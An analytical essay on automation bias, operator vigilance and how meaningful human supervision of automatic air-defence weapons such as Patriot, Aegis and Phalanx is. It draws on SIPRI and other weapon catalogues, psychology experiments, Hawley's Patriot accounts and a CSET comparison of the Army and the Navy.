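The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. How well people decide in that time depends partly on how they behave after hours of watching a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists have studied this behavior since the 1940s. Other researchers have tried to count the weapons that put people in this position. The counts show fairly well which automatic modes exist, but very little about how crews use them.

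### Counting the weapons

The largest public count of military systems with autonomous functions is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a year-long study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It lists 381 systems from 12 large arms-producing countries as of April 2017. Just over half carry no weapons, and many are on the list only because they can navigate by themselves.

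Boulanin and Verbruggen used company websites, trade guides, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system but often could not verify the details, so they colour-coded the information by reliability. In 154 of the systems, software helps with targeting.

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
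| Advises a person, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets from a platform that is unarmed, or may be | 24 |

Excluding the last row, between 49 and 80 of 130 weapons (38% to 62%) can attack by themselves. Most of the 31 doubtful ones are air-defence systems. In a footnote to the figure of 49, Boulanin and Verbruggen warn that open sources did not reveal whether the recognition software was connected to automatic fire control. The footnote probably belongs with the 31, which it fits much better, but if it is in the right place, the 49 is uncertain too.

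SIPRI also counted 56 types of air-defence system and found that at least 89 countries owned an automatic one. The definition covers any system whose computer can rank and select targets and "potentially" attack them, so these countries do not necessarily let weapons fire without approval. The oldest model still in use was the S-75, a Soviet missile from 1957.

SIPRI had little information on how crews use these weapons. It assumed that close-in weapons normally run with a person on the loop, because they are the last line of defence. But the captain of the Stark told reporters that his crew normally kept its Phalanx in manual mode.

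Bode and Watts looked at fewer systems in more depth. Of their 28 systems, 11 are close-in, 11 defend a wider area and six defend against ballistic missiles. They sought examples of each type from the leading producers and deliberately included weapons that had shot down airliners, as well as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had judged acceptable. This selection was sensible for close study, but percentages calculated from the 28 would not apply to air defence in general.

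*Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) uses sources much like SIPRI's: manufacturers' marketing material, defence ministries' fact sheets, think-tank reports, press articles and other databases, including SIPRI's own. Where the two studies agree, they may therefore be relying on the same source. Watts and Bode entered "No Data Available" where they found nothing, and they left out some systems altogether, including a Russian ballistic missile defence system.

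They also warn that a manufacturer may call a launcher "autonomous" to mean only that it can work without the rest of an air-defence network. A researcher who took the word at face value would wrongly record a weapon that fires by itself.

Official sources can differ widely on how automatic the Phalanx gun is. General Dynamics calls it "completely autonomous". In November 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British defence ministry, told Parliament that with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Both statements can be true if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising everything it later fires at. But a researcher who must put Phalanx in a single category has to choose between them, and neither statement shows how British crews use the gun.

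Brochures are fairly good evidence that a mode exists, because customers would soon notice if it didn't. They are poor evidence of how well it works and almost no evidence of how often crews switch it on. Bode and Watts accept this and add that the rules of engagement, which determine when a crew may use a mode, are mostly secret.

Later surveys have been narrower. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023) covers 24 loitering munitions, again mostly from public material. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) describes ten examples and notes that more of the producers are now from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. No later public count of air-defence systems seems to be as broad as SIPRI's, which is nearly ten years old and predates Ukraine's interceptor drones.

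### Automation bias and vigilance

Two problems can each make an operator useless as a check on a weapon. **Automation bias** means accepting a machine's advice against other evidence, which the operator may have seen. **Loss of vigilance** means failing to notice rare events during a long watch.

In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the classic vigilance experiment, which grew out of a wartime problem with radar operators. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. Twelve times every half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28% in each half-hour after that.

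Mackworth's volunteers had something to detect every two and a half minutes on average. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 faced only nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Such a watch is therefore probably harder than the experiment suggests, although a real missile alarm is easier to notice than the pointer the volunteers watched.

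Operators can miss more of a machine's errors when its reliability is constant. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people do several flight tasks at once while a computer watched the engine gauges for them and sometimes missed a fault. People noticed about 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. Navies want automatic guns to be consistent, but that consistency may also lead operators to stop checking them.

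Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the clearest experiments on automation bias in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flight task, and half of the students had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. When the computer failed to mention a problem, its users caught the problem 59% of the time, while students without a computer caught the same problems 97% of the time. When the computer gave wrong advice, its users followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it and the students had learned that those instruments were always right.

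Students in a simulator may care less about mistakes than sailors, who could kill someone on their own side. But Mosier and colleagues had found the same kinds of errors among professional airline pilots a year earlier, so training and experience do not seem to remove them.

A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a task closer to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew very little about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

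Soldiers may not behave like the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the public with people at the US Military Academy, which trains army officers. It examined both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which it defines as premature distrust of what an automated system produces. In air defence, an operator with automation bias may fire on a friendly jet, and one with algorithm aversion may let a missile through. People at the academy resemble future Patriot officers more than the public does, but most of them have probably never stood a real air-defence watch.

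None of these experiments shows how often a crew at war would accept a bad recommendation. Experimenters have to make the machine fail often enough to measure how people respond, whereas an operator at sea might see one dangerous error in a career. Seeing so few errors would probably make operators more trusting than the students were, but fear of killing people on their own side might make them less so.

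### Hawley and the Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic for controlling engagements came from Safeguard.

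Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost anything on the radar would have been a warhead and its commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. Before Patriot entered service, Hawley and his colleagues concluded that its software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous aircraft automatically, and in its first instructions the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

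That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with it. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the danger, but he failed to persuade the people who designed the system and its training. He writes that after the 2003 shoot-downs, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

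Hawley tells this story about himself, and people remember warnings that came true better than ones that didn't. But he wrote the paper 11 years before the accidents, so his diagnosis isn't just hindsight.

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, later asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers constant alertness an unrealistic demand. In the minute of panic, operators have to work out what is going on before they can decide whether to intervene. Patriot's automatic mode also has few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

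His main remedies concern training and trust:

- Crews should learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs checking, instead of hearing that it is always right.
- Instructors should use "tough cases" that force trainees to think. Before 2003, the training consisted largely of drills that crews could learn by rote.
- Operators should stay in the job long enough to become experts, which the Army's normal rotation of personnel prevents.

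The Army added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators how to question the computer's classification of a track. But as of 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training. In tests of new Patriot software, crews were still making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

This last observation is probably the most useful in Hawley's paper, because it comes from trained crews using the real system. But he gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how often crews made such mistakes in tests or whether the new training had made them rarer.

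Hawley thinks a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires automatic fire, and that operators who distrust the system and interfere too much would be overwhelmed. But he objects to using the same setting when what is in the sky is very different.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, puts more of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. One of its examples is the Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991 because its computer had been running for so long that it had lost precision in tracking. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Better-trained operators could hardly have detected the error from their screens. Hawley calls the 2003 shoot-downs "normal accidents", failures that sooner or later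 follow from a system's complexity, but the article argues that the 1991 failure was avoidable. If the article is right about Patriot more generally, closer contact between programmers and crews might save more lives than longer training courses.

### Patriot and Aegis: similar modes, different habits

If training and custom matter as much as Hawley thinks, two services with similar weapons should use them differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a November 2024 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and finds the two systems' modes nearly equivalent.

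| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode | Separate rules, which crews can switch on one by one |
| Official preference | Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Decisions by people |
| Who identifies a track | Often the computer | Several sailors, even when the system could do it alone |
| Training | Before 2003: rote drills, trust in the system | In a 1991 manual: warnings that equipment can fail |

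CSET concludes that the Army relied more on the automated system and the Navy more on its operators, and that neither approach prevented disaster. Army Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The comparison shows convincingly that services can use the same technology very differently, but it is weaker as an explanation of accidents. Patriot crews had a practical reason to prefer automatic mode, since ballistic missiles left them very little time, so the targets as well as the culture may explain the difference. There were also too few accidents to separate the two causes. CSET inferred automation bias from guidance, training texts and investigations, and nobody measured it in either service.

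One of the Navy texts that CSET quotes, a 1991 training manual, is more ambiguous than the comparison suggests. It warns sailors that the IFF equipment may be faulty and advises getting aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who follows that instruction relies on equipment that may be faulty, and applies a fixed rule almost as mechanically as a computer would.

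A month after CSET published its comparison, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet, partly because people relied too much on the ship's technology. This was automation bias in the Navy, the service that supposedly relies more on human judgement. The habits CSET describes may have weakened since the 1990s, or they may never have been as strong as the manuals imply.

### Is supervision only nominal?

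Heyns, along with Bode and Watts, draws the more radical conclusion that a person watching an automatic weapon may have no real control over it. They argue that the operator has too little time to think and knows only what the machine displays, so the operator's veto cannot correct the machine's mistakes.

Bode and Watts point to five close-in systems, including Goalkeeper and Britain's Rapier, that need only about six seconds from detecting a target to firing. They question how anyone could deliberate in that time. Nobody could against a supersonic missile, and the time available to Phalanx leads to much the same conclusion.

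The machine can react in as little as six seconds, but a propeller-driven drone may take minutes to arrive. If an automatic weapon fires at the drone after six seconds, it fires that soon because of its settings. A designer could make the weapon show what it has selected and wait before firing on anything that slow.

How long a person can still stop an attack matters more than how fast the machine decides, which Heyns measured in nanoseconds. Patriot operators, for instance, can abort a missile in flight.

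Lack of time also does not explain many of the worst mistakes. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. Bode and Watts themselves say that four minutes passed between the Iranian airliner's appearance on Vincennes's radar and the decision to fire, which is enough time to read an altitude twice. The claim about time is therefore right for fast missiles but mostly wrong for aircraft, which are the targets a crew is most likely to hit by mistake.

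The claim about information is stronger. A Patriot operator in a closed van sees symbols that a computer has already sorted. Even correct data can mislead if the display changes without warning. Bode and Watts describe how Aegis gave the Iranian airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone on Vincennes who asked about the old number may have heard the descending jet's altitude instead of the airliner's.

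Still, operators do not always have to rely on the machine's conclusions. The captain of the frigate Sides, who had the same radar data as Vincennes, noticed that the aircraft did not behave like a fighter. A camera can also provide evidence that a radar cannot. Thales, which makes the Crotale missile system, says its infrared camera lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, and even a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. That is a sales claim, and clouds would block the camera's view.

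Each claim holds only some of the time, so an operator with a veto might still catch some mistakes. Suppose a weapon wrongly selects 100 friendly aircraft. The operator has enough time in 80 cases, and in half of those has information from a source that has not failed. (These numbers are invented.) If the operator believes that information over the machine 35% of the time, as the students in Skitka's experiment did, the operator saves 14 aircraft.

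| Change | Aircraft saved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Training doubles the share of operators who believe the other source | 28 |
| Every operator has another source, with no extra training | 28 |
| Both | 56 |

By these numbers, supervision is poor but not nominal, and it can improve a great deal. Training helps only operators who have something to compare with the machine's answer, so Hawley's courses would help much more in a van that also had a camera or a good link to headquarters. Heyns is right about missiles that arrive in six seconds, because operators almost never have enough time, and neither training nor a second source of information would help.

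This arithmetic leaves out the errors that operators can introduce. An operator who can veto the system's decisions will sometimes veto a correct one, and an operator in the loop may fire when the machine would not have. SIPRI concluded from the Vincennes case that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use if the crew lack training or the display is too complex.

### Control before the engagement

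Defenders of automatic weapons can argue that people exercise control before the last few seconds, by choosing the criteria, sectors and mode in advance, when they have time to think. Heyns partly agreed, writing that people would remain in a "wider loop" because they set a weapon's goals and decide when to switch it on or off. SIPRI found that crews generally keep air-defence computers up to date with the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft, which the computers use to work out where it is safe to fire. Entering an airline route correctly protects every airliner on it, even when the operator is tired or looking elsewhere.

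Americans for Responsible Innovation wants control applied even earlier, before the government awards a contract. It considers brittleness a design problem that operators cannot fix, and wants a certification process that requires developers to show where a system can be trusted and how it is most likely to fail. This would have helped with Patriot, whose automatic mode came from a weapon designed for a different purpose, but would do less for Aegis because its crews write many of the rules themselves.

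Bode and Watts argue that control at the moment of use is decisive, whatever people did earlier. Their argument is strongest when the situation changes, as it did for Patriot in 2003. According to Brookings, coalition forces quickly took control of the air, and unchanged settings that had been reasonable for the expected missile attacks became dangerous to allied aircraft.

This is a good reason not to rely on settings alone, but it doesn't follow that a person should veto individual shots. Somebody could have noticed the change and ordered a different mode. That is much easier than catching one false track in a few seconds, because the change lasted for weeks and headquarters knew about it. It requires a commander whose job includes checking every few hours whether the settings still match what is flying.

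Changing the settings also has drawbacks. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came after the order.

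A compromise that allows automatic fire only against ballistic missiles, and requires human approval for everything else, can still endanger aircraft. The battery that killed Lieutenant White was in an automatic mode meant only for ballistic missiles. The interceptor found no missile where the false track was, and homed in on his jet.
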